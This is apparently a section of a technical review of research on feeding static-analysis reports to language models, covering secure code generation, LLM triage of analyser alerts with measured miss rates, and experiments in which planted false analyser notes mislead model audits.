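*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) included a control without the analyser. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote Python programs, and the researchers judged the programs' security without using the analysers that supplied the feedback. In their main method, called Steering, Semgrep checks the program after every line. If it raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation for fixing it to the prompt, and lets the model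 continue from there.

The table shows DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which an analyser had flagged a model's solution, so it suits this kind of feedback well. GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and whether it was secure.

| Feedback | Works and is secure | Works | Output tokens, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1.0 |
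| Model's own critique | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3 |
| Bandit reports in a repair loop | **66.2%** | 77.6% | 9.8 |
| Semgrep alerts with recommendations (Steering) | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7 |
| Semgrep messages as code comments | 45.7% | 81.3% | 1.9 |

Bandit is a security analyser for Python. Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 11.9 points, while the model's self-critique raised it by 11.0 points without an analyser. On this benchmark, the analyser mainly saved output tokens, since Steering used less than a tenth as many as self-critique.

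Steering's gain may not come from Semgrep's alerts alone, because the model also received recommendations that GPT-5.2 had written in advance for each Semgrep rule. The method that inserted only Semgrep's message, as a comment in the code, did worse than no feedback, although the difference was not statistically significant. The two methods also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the recommendations.

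Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method on any benchmark. They often removed the code that Semgrep flagged and then failed to get the program working again without it. One rule flags `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. Replacing it can mean rewriting a large part of the program. Of 33 programs in which this alert interrupted DeepSeek, the model made 21 secure and broke none. Qwen2.5 72B made 2 of 63 secure and broke 23. It did better with a rule that requires only a different XML library, fixing 9 of 99 programs and breaking 6.

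On a second benchmark, SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, but Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. The model received no alerts about the rest, so it could not have fixed them by following alerts more skilfully.

A more serious problem appeared on the third benchmark, BaxBench, whose tasks require a web server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0` so that other machines can reach it. A Semgrep rule warns against this. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but in 79 of 83 cases they changed the address anyway. The server then ran, but nobody could reach it. For DeepSeek, Steering lowered the share of working and secure applications from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share of applications that were successfully attacked also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because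 attackers could not reach some of the servers either.

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that software should remove such alerts before the model sees them, because instructing the model to ignore them is not enough. This is a strong argument for filtering in the response wrapper even when reports are short, since Steering never shows the model more than two alerts at a time. The models did not always act on the alerts, however. When Semgrep flagged requests to user-supplied web addresses, which many tasks require, DeepSeek kept the flagged code in about half of the cases.

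The study also shows that measuring success with the analyser itself is misleading. On RiskyPy, four methods that used an analyser were each tested on three models, and the share of working programs without alerts increased in all 12 comparisons. The independent judge found a significant improvement in only 2 of the 12. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with each of two human experts on about 73% of programs, though the experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

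Earlier work also suggests that a clean report doesn't mean a program is secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a manual check that found 61% of a model's code samples secure. CodeQL raised no alerts on 80% of the samples, and Semgrep raised none on 60%. Semgrep's total was close to the manual one, but that does not mean it picked the same samples, and the researchers found both tools' results too different from the human judgements to rely on. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*. They fed reports from Bandit and Pylint, a general code checker, back to a model and concluded that this can significantly improve the quality of its code.

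Feedback from CodeQL did somewhat better with a newer model. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds to repair its code and compared four kinds of feedback. Hidden tests determined whether each program worked and was secure. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share that passed changed as follows:

| Source of feedback | Change on hidden tests |
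|---|---|
| Attacks on the running program, with a check of what happened (FALCON) | **+25.2 points** |
| CodeQL alerts | +6.7 points |
| A model that reads the code and judges it | 0.0 points |
| Tests written by a model, with expected results | −1.7 points |

The last two rows serve as a rough control, since they show that extra rounds of revision do not automatically help. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 119 tasks, so CodeQL's gain amounts to eight programs. Each arm started from its own first drafts, which adds some random variation. FALCON, the researchers' own system, gained 30 programs. It runs the code and shows the model an attack that succeeded, which gives the model evidence of an actual failure as well as a warning of a possible one.

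### Saving steps

A tool can be worthwhile even if the model solves no additional problems with it, as long as it saves work. FlowPlan, the set of graph tools for program repair described earlier, is the clearest example. Sepidband and colleagues ran Claude Code with and without it on two benchmarks of Python repairs and on SecBench, which contains vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. These are the results for the version that shows the agent control flow graphs:

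| Benchmark | Model | Solved, without → with FlowPlan | Tokens, relative to Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% → 46.8% | 47% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% → 56.3% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.0% → 58.7% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% → 70.6% | 73% |
| SecBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.0% → 30.8% | 68% |
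| SecBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.9% → 42.0% | 94% |

With the analyser, models solved more problems in some experiments and fewer in others, but none of these differences was significant. The token savings were significant except for Sonnet 5 on SecBench, and were largest where the agent's runs had been longest. With Haiku 4.5 on the Python benchmarks, about three quarters of the saving came after the agent's first edit.

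No arm of the experiment used FlowPlan's fixed procedure without the graphs, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The procedure limits retries and gives the agent a clear stopping point, and an agent that stops checking its work sooner saves tokens with or without program analysis. Results from one rival method suggest that the procedure matters. That method forbids the agent to run any code and withholds the software needed to do so. It cut token use to between 56% and 81% of the baseline, again without a significant change in the number of problems solved, and with Sonnet 5 it saved more tokens than FlowPlan on two of the three benchmarks.

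The agents also often used the graphs imprecisely. With Haiku 4.5, they identified the part of the graph changed by the official fix in only 47% of sessions. Once they had written down a plan, their edit matched it 91% of the time. FlowPlan can confirm that an edit does what the agent intended, but not that the intended change is correct.

The software that connects a model to its tools can affect results as much as the tools themselves. In *Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration*, Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo (2026) tested HexStrike-AI, an open-source MCP server with more than 150 security tools, on 86 training challenges. The same DeepSeek model did about twice as well with one client program as with another. After the researchers repaired existing tools, changed how the agent behaved and added eleven new tools, the overall success rate rose from 55.4% to 72.0%.

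That increase overstates the benefit. Gerard and colleagues reran only the attempts that had failed, so the total could not go down, and a few attempts would probably have succeeded the second time by luck. They also acknowledge that they tuned the changes on the same challenges they used to measure them. Most of the remaining failures came from the model's reasoning or the test environment, not from a missing tool.

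## Benchmarks of models that sort real alerts from false ones

A model that triages alerts can keep a false alarm, which wastes some of a developer's time, or discard a real defect, in which case probably nobody will look at that alert again. The benchmarks measure the first kind of error far more thoroughly than the second.

### One prompt per alert

An early system, LLM4SA, gives the model one prompt per alert, as does the later ZeroFalse. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Inspecting Thousands of Static Bug Warnings with Large Language Model*, ran it on alerts from three analysers for C and C++. LLM4SA starts from the lines named in the alert, follows data and control dependences to other statements, and adds to the prompt every function that contains any of them. A stronger version adds three worked examples for the type of bug. The system collects several answers and accepts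 a verdict only if at least 70% of them agree; otherwise it labels the alert "unknown". With GPT-3.5, this cost $0.31 per alert.

Wen and colleagues report a precision of 81.1% and a recall of 94.6% over 9,547 alerts, with real defects as the positive class. But 6,904 of these alerts come from Juliet, a suite of small synthetic test programs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) points out that about 84% of the Juliet alerts are real. A filter that kept them all would have a precision of about 84% and a recall of 100% on Juliet.

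The other alerts come from three embedded operating systems and eleven applications, where real defects are rare. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| | Alerts left | Real ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Analysers alone | 2,643 | 54 |
| LLM4SA without examples | 1,580 | 42 |
| LLM4SA with examples | 1,137 | 51 |

The stronger version removed more than half of the alerts and lost only three real ones, but a developer would still have to read about 22 alerts for each real defect. This is hard to see in the paper because the figure labelled precision for these projects is actually accuracy. For Cppcheck's alerts on the operating systems, the paper reports 66.3% precision, but only 11 of the 205 remaining alerts (5.4%) were real.

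The labels are also uncertain. A doctoral student checked the 749 alerts on the operating systems in six hours, about 29 seconds each, and may have missed real defects.

### Agents on the OWASP Benchmark

An agent can open other files and search the code before it decides whether an alert is real. Xiong and Zhang tested the agents Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each with three models. Aider finished in a single round, so it works much like an ordinary prompt. The other two averaged between 7 and 27 rounds.

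Together, the four analysers flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark (98.3%). Each agent received the alerts for one program and decided whether they described a real vulnerability. For comparison, the models also judged the same alerts from a plain prompt containing the complete flagged file. The table shows the share of safe programs still flagged afterwards.

| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
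|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | **6.3%** |
| DeepSeek Chat | **11.2%** | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, left about 83 safe programs flagged. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 programs that this combination judged correctly and Claude alone did not. In about half of them, the agent had read at least one file besides the flagged one. For example, BenchmarkTest00866 seems to use a request parameter in a file path, but a helper class in another file always returns the text `bar`. In BenchmarkTest00105, the attacker's text reaches a database query only if 7 × 18 + 106 is 200 or less. The agent used Python to calculate the result, 232, and concluded that the text never reaches the query.

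The benchmark and its answers are public, so a model could have memorised them. When Xiong and Zhang gave the models only the names of the programs, the models guessed right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. They probably had not memorised the answers by program name, but they may still have learned the benchmark's recurring tricks.

### Real defects that the filters discarded

All these results concern safe programs. Xiong and Zhang ran only the best combination on the vulnerable ones. It completed 1,411 runs and labelled 314 of the vulnerabilities (22.25%) as false alarms. The miss rate depended heavily on the type of vulnerability:

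| Type | Real vulnerabilities labelled as false alarms |
|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

Based on these percentages, the last four types account for about 289 of the 314 suppressed bugs. The agent missed only about 2.4% of the bugs in the benchmark's other seven types.

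For an injection alert, the agent has to work out whether an attacker's text reaches a dangerous operation, and it can find the answer in the code. For a weak-hashing alert, it may be obvious that the program uses an outdated algorithm, but whether this counts as a vulnerability depends on a security policy or on what the program protects. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent dismissed such alerts as advice on good practice or assumed safeguards that did not exist. A response wrapper could avoid most of these wrong dismissals by passing such alerts straight to a developer.

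Deshapriya and colleagues found a similar divide among alerts about code quality. They labelled alerts from two analysers by hand and gave three models the relevant coding standard with each alert. The best model's F1 for identifying false alarms ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across four datasets. o4-mini was right about 101 of 105 alerts on missing comments in one dataset. In another, the three models were each right about only 21 to 26 of 45 alerts on the Law of Demeter, a guideline on which objects a method should use directly.

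More elaborate prompting did not help with the difficult rules. A majority vote over five answers brought no significant improvement. When several instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro debated each Law of Demeter alert, accuracy fell from 64% to 33%.

The OWASP programs are artificial, so Xiong and Zhang also tested 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, 31 false and 19 real. These counts are calculated from the percentages they reported. Some totals are lower because some runs produced no verdict.

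| Model and software | False alarms removed | Real defects discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain prompt | 19 of 31 | 5 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, plain prompt | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 24 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

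GPT-5 with OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false alarms in this test, the highest rate among the agents and the one quoted in the paper's summary, but it also discarded two thirds of the real defects. SWE-agent with Claude, the best combination on the OWASP programs, did little better here than Claude with a plain prompt. The test has only 50 alerts, so small differences between rows mean little, and one person labelled 48 of the alerts.

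### The same error rates among 1,000 alerts

Suppose an analyser scans ordinary code and raises 1,000 alerts, of which only 50 are real. SWE-agent with Claude then filters them with the error rates from the OWASP Benchmark:

- Of the 950 false alarms, 6.3% remain, which is about 60.
- Of the 50 real defects, 77.75% remain, which is about 39. The other 11 are lost.

Developers would read 99 alerts instead of 1,000, and the share of real ones would rise from 5% to 39%. The filter would discard 901 alerts, of which 890 are false and 11 are real. With false alarms as the positive class, its precision would be 98.8% and its recall 93.7%. Both figures look excellent even though the filter would lose more than a fifth of the real defects.

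Real projects may differ a lot from the benchmark. The filter would probably lose at most one of the 50 defects if they were all SQL injections, but it would lose about 42 if they were all cases of weak hashing. The next table applies the same combination's error rates from three datasets to the 1,000 alerts. The third dataset, described below, contains recent alerts from C and C++ projects.

| Error rates from | False alarms left | Real defects left | Real defects lost |
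|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark | 60 | 39 | 11 |
| Real Java projects | 339 | 37 | 13 |
| Real C and C++ projects | 43 | 48 | 2 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough, since each row is based on at most 50 alerts. Even so, a team can't rely on published error rates for its own code. It would need to label a sample of its own alerts, with enough real defects among them to estimate how many the filter wrongly discards.

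### Searching the code or reading it in one pass

For the C and C++ test, Xiong and Zhang chose five projects with vulnerabilities that developers fixed between January and March 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. The model therefore can't have seen these fixes in training. Two people labelled 50 CodeQL alerts, agreed on 43 at first and settled the other seven by discussion. They labelled 28 alerts as real and 22 as false.

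The researchers then removed the agent's abilities one at a time and also tried several single prompts, always with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Setup | False alarms found (of 22) | Real alerts discarded (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 21 | 1 |
| Agent without configuration files | 21 | 0 |
| Agent without calculations and similar checks | 20 | 3 |
| Agent without access to other files | 10 | 0 |
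| Agent limited to one turn | 9 | 1 |
| Plain prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Plain prompt with the files the agent had read | 8 | 1 |
| Plain prompt with related code chosen by fixed rules | 12 | 2 |
| Plain prompt with LLM4SA's instructions | 17 | 9 |

The full agent found 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% for the plain prompt. Without access to other files, the agent mostly answered "unknown" where it had previously been right. This made it less useful but no more dangerous, as long as the plugin keeps undecided alerts. LLM4SA's instructions doubled the number of false alarms found, but the model also discarded nine real alerts. In this variant, the model received the whole flagged file instead of code selected by LLM4SA's own method.

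The files the agent had read made no difference when Claude received them all at once, so missing context can't explain the gap. Xiong and Zhang conclude that the agent's advantage comes from gathering evidence and reasoning in steps.

The alerts suggest how this works. When the agent had only one turn, it lost 14 correct verdicts, 12 of them on false alarms about unused static variables. A single later use of the variable refutes such an alert. In the media player mpv, for example, `registry_listener` is declared at line 272 and used at line 336. An agent that searches for the name gets back a few lines, including the one that shows the use. A model that receives whole files has to notice that line among hundreds of others and give its verdict in the same answer. Xiong and Zhang do not list which alerts the model got wrong when given the plain prompt and the extra files, but they were probably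 much the same ones.

The test is also less impressive because those 12 alerts are more than half of the false alarms, and an ordinary text search could probably have resolved most of them. The agent's large lead may therefore shrink on alerts that require more reasoning. The agent discarded only one of 28 real alerts, but with so small a sample, the true rate of lost defects could be as high as about 18%.

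### Checking an alert or hunting for other flaws

Xiong and Zhang also studied runs on the OWASP programs in which an agent had kept a false alarm. Most often, the agent had confirmed a different weakness from the one in the alert. For example, when an error occurs, the weak-cryptography programs show the user a stack trace, which lists the method calls in progress. The agents correctly flagged that this could reveal sensitive information, but then marked the cryptography alert as real.

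In other runs, the models assumed the worst case. In 12 of 47 weak-cryptography programs, they flagged a weak algorithm in code that never runs. In 4 of 10 cookie programs, they reported a vulnerability only because the cookie lacked `SameSite`, a protection against forged requests from other websites, although the alert concerned a different setting.

Less often, the models identified a suspicious pattern but did not analyse the code further. In four programs flagged for cross-site scripting, they identified that the program formats text and sends it to the browser, but did not account for earlier code that had made the text safe.

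The first two errors help explain why DeepSeek Chat did worse with SWE-agent than with a plain prompt. DeepSeek judged 145 safe programs correctly with the plain prompt but wrongly as an agent. In its explanations for these, the agent mentioned exception handling 97 times, information disclosure 93 times and stack traces 80 times, often several together. Xiong and Zhang call this scope drift, because the agent had moved from checking the alert to looking for any vulnerability. Taking more steps gave it more chances to object to something unrelated to the alert.

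Besides causing scope drift, the agent software must have corrected about 120 of DeepSeek's earlier mistakes, because the share of safe programs still flagged rose by only 1.9 percentage points, or about 25 programs. It did much better on command injection and much worse on cookies and cryptography.

Some of these errors could be useful in practice, because confirming an alert counts as an error in the benchmark if the reported vulnerability is absent, even when the agent has found another real flaw. A plugin could have one field for the verdict on the alert's own CWE and another for anything else the model finds. That might preserve the extra findings without confirming a false alarm, but the study did not test it.

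The detailed analysis covers only runs in which the agent kept a false alarm. It does not explain the 314 suppressed bugs, so the reasons for this more harmful error are still largely conjecture.

### The cost of an agent per alert

Xiong and Zhang report these average costs per alert:

| Model | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $0.047 | $0.187 | $0.150 |
| DeepSeek Chat | $0.003 | $0.025 | $0.022 |
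| GPT-5 | $0.031 | $0.060 | $0.105 |

SWE-agent with Claude used about 131,000 tokens per alert. At that rate, checking all 3,426 alerts from the 79 Java versions in Vul4J would cost about $510, compared with about $10 for Aider with DeepSeek. Labelling the 50 Java alerts by hand took about 20 hours, or 24 minutes each. Even the most expensive agent costs far less than human labelling, so how many real defects it misses matters more than its price.

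Deshapriya and colleagues found that extra model calls raised the cost per alert without significantly improving accuracy. One answer from o4-mini cost 0.9 cents, a debate cost 3.7 cents and a vote over five answers cost 4.6 cents.

### VulnSAGE and the alerts nobody checked

Newer systems give the model less freedom. BugLens, described in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, guides the model through structured reasoning steps. EVIDENT, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), leaves the verdict to a sound analyser. VulnSAGE lets the model interpret the code but uses software to check the facts behind its interpretation.

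VulnSAGE starts from the lines in the analyser's report and collects related code through a graph based on Joern's. Unlike ordinary program slicing, it also follows relations that show what a value means, such as where a buffer is declared or which parameter receives each call argument.

For example, the analyser Infer warned that a string copied in the web server nginx might overflow a buffer, because it could find no upper limit on the string's length. The string comes from a table whose longest entry is 6 bytes, and the buffer holds 2,048. The data dependences lead to the table but not to the buffer's declaration, so an ordinary slice would leave out the buffer's size, which is needed to judge the alert.

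If the report contains a path, VulnSAGE first collects everything one step away from each line on that path. If the report names only one location, VulnSAGE collects everything up to three steps away from it. The model can then request more code in up to ten rounds.

The model must cite the relations in the program that support its verdict, such as a function receiving a particular object. Software checks these relations against the graph. If one does not hold, the model gets one chance to correct its citations, and an argument that still fails does not count. An alert is marked "uncertain" if neither side has a valid argument. The software can confirm that a function receives the right object, but the model still has to judge whether the function initialises it adequately.

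*VulnSAGE* reports a test with GPT-5.5 on 187 labelled alerts. The system rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. On 48 alerts from the image library libtiff, it accepted four false alarms as real. That number rose to 16 without the initial step that selects code, and to 14 without the step that checks the cited relations.

With the same model, however, LLM4SA rejected almost as many false alarms, 86 of the 97. On the 87 alerts from real projects, VulnSAGE was right 77 times and LLM4SA 75 times. Much of the progress since 2024 therefore seems to come from better models.

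The systems differed more in how many of their positive verdicts could be reproduced. VulnSAGE has a model write an input that should trigger the defect, then runs the program with it. This reproduced 25 of VulnSAGE's positive verdicts but only 3 of LLM4SA's. Part of the gap comes from the test, because only VulnSAGE could look up more code while writing the input.

The researchers then ran five analysers on the 200 C and C++ projects with the most stars on GitHub and gave VulnSAGE all the alerts about five kinds of memory error:

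| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts from the analysers | 45,440 |
| Alerts that VulnSAGE judged real | 1,040 |
| Suspected defects after merging alerts with the same cause | 486 |
| Suspected defects that could run in the test environment | 154 |
| Defects reproduced | 104 |

One of the reproduced defects was in libtiff. A program read a length of 4,294,967,301 bytes from an image file and stored it in a variable too small to hold it, which left the value 5. It then reserved five bytes of memory and tried to write data of the full length into them. Project maintainers had responded to 26 of the 104 defects and confirmed 24, ten of which were previously unknown.

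These results are good evidence about the alerts VulnSAGE kept. At least two thirds of the suspected defects that could be tested were real, and a failed attempt does not prove that the others were false. The results provide almost no evidence about the 44,400 alerts it discarded. A filter that discarded half of the real defects could have produced the same table. The paper reports no check of a sample of the discarded alerts, and it does not separate those judged false from those marked "uncertain".

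The labelled alerts can't fill this gap. Among those from real projects, VulnSAGE rejected 4 of 40 real defects and accepted 4 of 47 false alarms. At that rate, it would have accepted more than 3,700 false alarms in the large scan, but it accepted only 1,040 alerts in total. Either the false alarms in the scan were easier to recognise, or VulnSAGE was stricter in accepting alerts there. If it was stricter, it probably also rejected a larger share of the real defects.

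Reviewing a random sample of the discarded alerts would give a direct estimate of how many are real, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 500 and found no real defect, up to about 0.6% of the discarded alerts, or about 270, could still be real at 95% confidence. At 24 minutes per alert, checking 500 would take 200 hours. It would take less work to check whether any alerts VulnSAGE discarded match vulnerabilities that maintainers fixed after the scan, but this would cover only defects that someone else has found.

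## Experiments in which the analyser's report is false

Triage benchmarks depend on the errors that analysers happen to make. Researchers can also plant errors, giving a model the same function once with a true report and once with a false one. Apart from some random variation, any change in the verdict must be caused by the report. Planted errors also let researchers study false assurances, which wrongly state that a check exists or that an operation is safe. A model that accepts a false assurance can miss a real defect.

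Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran a large experiment of this kind. It used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions and eleven model configurations from four vendors, for a total of 16,572 audits. They first ran two small studies of deepseek-chat, DeepSeek's flash model with its reasoning mode off. In the first, the model predicted the output of short Python programs and explained its steps. None of its 337 claims about the code's structure was wrong, so an analyser would have had nothing to correct.

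In the second study, the model audited 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable and a fixed version. It judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without an analyser's notes and in 11 with them. When it had to work through the notes as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it called more functions safe once it had completed the list. Several times, it reached the right verdict by itself and then abandoned it because a note contradicted it. Liu and Gao therefore designed the main experiment to measure how much weight a model gives to the notes.

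### Six versions of the notes

The functions come from PrimeVul, a dataset of real functions before and after a security fix. Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which examines one function at a time. For each risky operation, such as an array access, it labels the conditions that hold on every path to the operation as "holds here" and anything important that the function does not guarantee as "concern".

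One pair comes from GPAC, a multimedia program. This is a simplified reconstruction of the vulnerable version:

```c
11  if (pps_id > 255)
12      return -1;
    ...
    entry = table[pps_id];
```

The variable `pps_id` can be negative, in which case the program accesses memory before the start of the array. The fix changes the condition in line 11 to `(pps_id < 0) || (pps_id > 255)`. In shortened form, the true note and its false counterparts look like this:

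```text
Vulnerable version, true note
  holds here: pps_id <= 255
  concern:    pps_id may be negative

Vulnerable version, false assurance
  holds here: pps_id <= 255
  holds here: pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)

Fixed version, false alarm
  concern:    pps_id may be negative
```

Line 12 contains only `return -1;`, so a model can refute the assurance by reading the function, and it can refute the alarm by reading line 11 of the fixed version.

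The model audited the same functions under up to six conditions:

- no notes
- all true notes
- only true notes about the operations that the fix affects
- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances, on vulnerable versions
- false alarms, on fixed versions

The code and the task stayed the same. The main comparison is between false and true notes about the same operations, so the presence of notes cannot explain a difference.

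### The effect on verdicts

True notes hardly improved accuracy. On the main set of 187 pairs, showing all the true notes raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +7. Deepseek-flash, the same model with reasoning switched on, also gained 2 points. Restricting the notes to the operations affected by the fix gave gains of 6 and 4 points, neither significant. True notes about other operations made practically no difference. In the Go audit described earlier, structural facts likewise did not help models find more bugs.

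False notes had a larger effect, which depended on their direction. The table shows the first four configurations, with changes in percentage points and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found, true notes → false assurances | Change | Fixed functions cleared, true notes → false alarms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | −11 (−18 to −4) | 67% → 79% | +12 (+4 to +19) |
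| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% → 90% | +4 (−4 to +11) | 37% → 55% | +18 (+6 to +30) |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% → 83% | −14 (−28 to −3) | 29% → 32% | +4 (−14 to +21) |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | −1 (−8 to +7) | 31% → 39% | +7 (−3 to +18) |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with true notes. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The result for deepseek-v4-pro is less certain because it comes from only 29 functions.

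Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points each for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

A false alarm can improve a verdict, and the models' answers suggest that it does so by directing the model to a check it might otherwise never look at closely. The model typically goes to the operation named in the alarm, finds the supposedly missing check, and concludes that the alarm is wrong. After a false assurance, the model more often repeats it as a fact and moves on to other operations.

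False assurances look somewhat worse when compared with true notes than they would when compared with no notes. A true note on a vulnerable function often points directly to the missing check, as in the GPAC example, so replacing it with a false assurance removes a good hint as well as adding a misleading one. Relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes, so an audit without notes would perhaps have avoided only half of its 11-point loss. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons do not cover exactly the same functions.

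### Measuring the asymmetry

Changes in accuracy are a poor measure of how far a model follows false notes. With relevant true notes, qwen-plus called 77% of all functions vulnerable. A false alarm has little room to push such a model further, and a false assurance has to overcome its strong tendency to flag code. Liu and Gao therefore measure how far verdicts move in the direction of the false note:

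```text
assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances
                  − share judged safe with true notes
                  (vulnerable functions)

alarm shift     = share judged vulnerable with false alarms
                  − share judged vulnerable with true notes
                  (fixed functions)

A = assurance shift − alarm shift
```

Suppose a model judges 20 vulnerable functions. It calls 4 of them safe when given true notes and 7 when given false assurances, so the assurance shift is 7/20 − 4/20 = +0.15. It also judges 20 fixed functions, and calls 8 of them vulnerable when given true notes and 6 when given false alarms. The alarm shift is 6/20 − 8/20 = −0.10, which is negative because the false alarms led the model to call fewer functions vulnerable. The asymmetry *A* is 0.15 − (−0.10) = +0.25.

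If false alarms had instead raised the number of fixed functions the model called vulnerable from 8 to 11, both shifts would be +0.15 and *A* would be 0, meaning that the model followed false notes equally in both directions.

Liu and Gao defined the measure after seeing the results of the first four configurations, for which *A* averaged +0.13. Because the measure might merely have fitted those results, they wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running the seven new models. They also recorded digital fingerprints of the documents, although no outside party confirmed the date. For the new models, *A* averaged +0.16, with a 95% interval from +0.10 to +0.24. It was positive for all of them except kimi-k2.6, which called most functions vulnerable and hardly reacted to either kind of false note. Five of the seven models had individual intervals that excluded zero.

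*A* can be positive even if false assurances have no effect. If false alarms backfired by 0.10, for example, *A* would still be +0.10. In the first four configurations, most of the asymmetry came from backfiring alarms, as the average shift was only +0.03 for assurances and −0.10 for alarms. In the seven new models, the averages were +0.11 and −0.06, so about two thirds of the asymmetry came from models accepting false assurances. The replication is therefore also the better evidence that false assurances mislead models.

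### Whether models can refute a false assurance

The models disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances. Liu and Gao used software to search the answers for statements that a note was wrong. It found them in 80% of deepseek-chat's answers about false alarms and 28% of those about false assurances, compared with 61% and 24% for kimi-k3. The search missed about a quarter of the disputes, so the true rates are higher.

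Nine of the eleven configurations showed this pattern. The exceptions were kimi-k2.6, which disputed false assurances and false alarms at similar rates, and qwen-plus, which disputed 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms. When qwen-plus disputed a false assurance, it then judged the function correctly in 35 of 37 cases.

A model may fail to dispute a false assurance because it doesn't check it, or because it checks it and misses the error. The second is plausible because refuting an alarm only requires finding one check in the code, while refuting an assurance requires establishing that no such check exists. To separate these explanations, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat each function again with a numbered list of claims and asked it to decide whether the code confirmed or refuted each one.

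| Type of claim | Number | Refuted | Confirmed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarms | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True assurances | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True concerns | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

When asked, the model refuted 76% of the false assurances and very few of the true ones. Liu and Gao conclude that the model can usually find the error, and that its main failure is not looking for it.

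The figures of 76% and 79% make the two tasks look more similar than they are. The model refuted only 70% of the false alarms about an arbitrary operation elsewhere in the function, but 93% of those that described the problem removed by the fix and all of those that wrongly reported a missing check on a relevant operation. The difference is also larger for whole functions. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 vulnerable versions and every false alarm for 48 fixed versions. False assurances are therefore somewhat harder to refute, but this can hardly explain the whole gap between 28% and 80%.

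In the last row of the table, the model refuted 45% of the true concerns, so a plugin that let it delete every concern it refuted during triage would lose a lot of correct information. Many true concerns are harmless in context, so this does not mean the model would suppress 45% of real defects.

### Instructions and separate checks

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. For three of them, the table shows how many vulnerable functions the model found despite false assurances.

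| Change | Model | Functions used | Found, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | Main set | 64% → 82% |
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | New set | 38% → 45% (not significant) |
| Separate check, refuted claims left out | deepseek-chat | Development set | +6 points |
| Separate check, refuted claims shown | deepseek-chat | Development set | 59% → 72% |
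| Separate check, refuted claims shown | deepseek-chat | Test set | 54% → 66% |
| Separate check, refuted claims shown | qwen-plus | Test set | 78% → 84% (not significant) |

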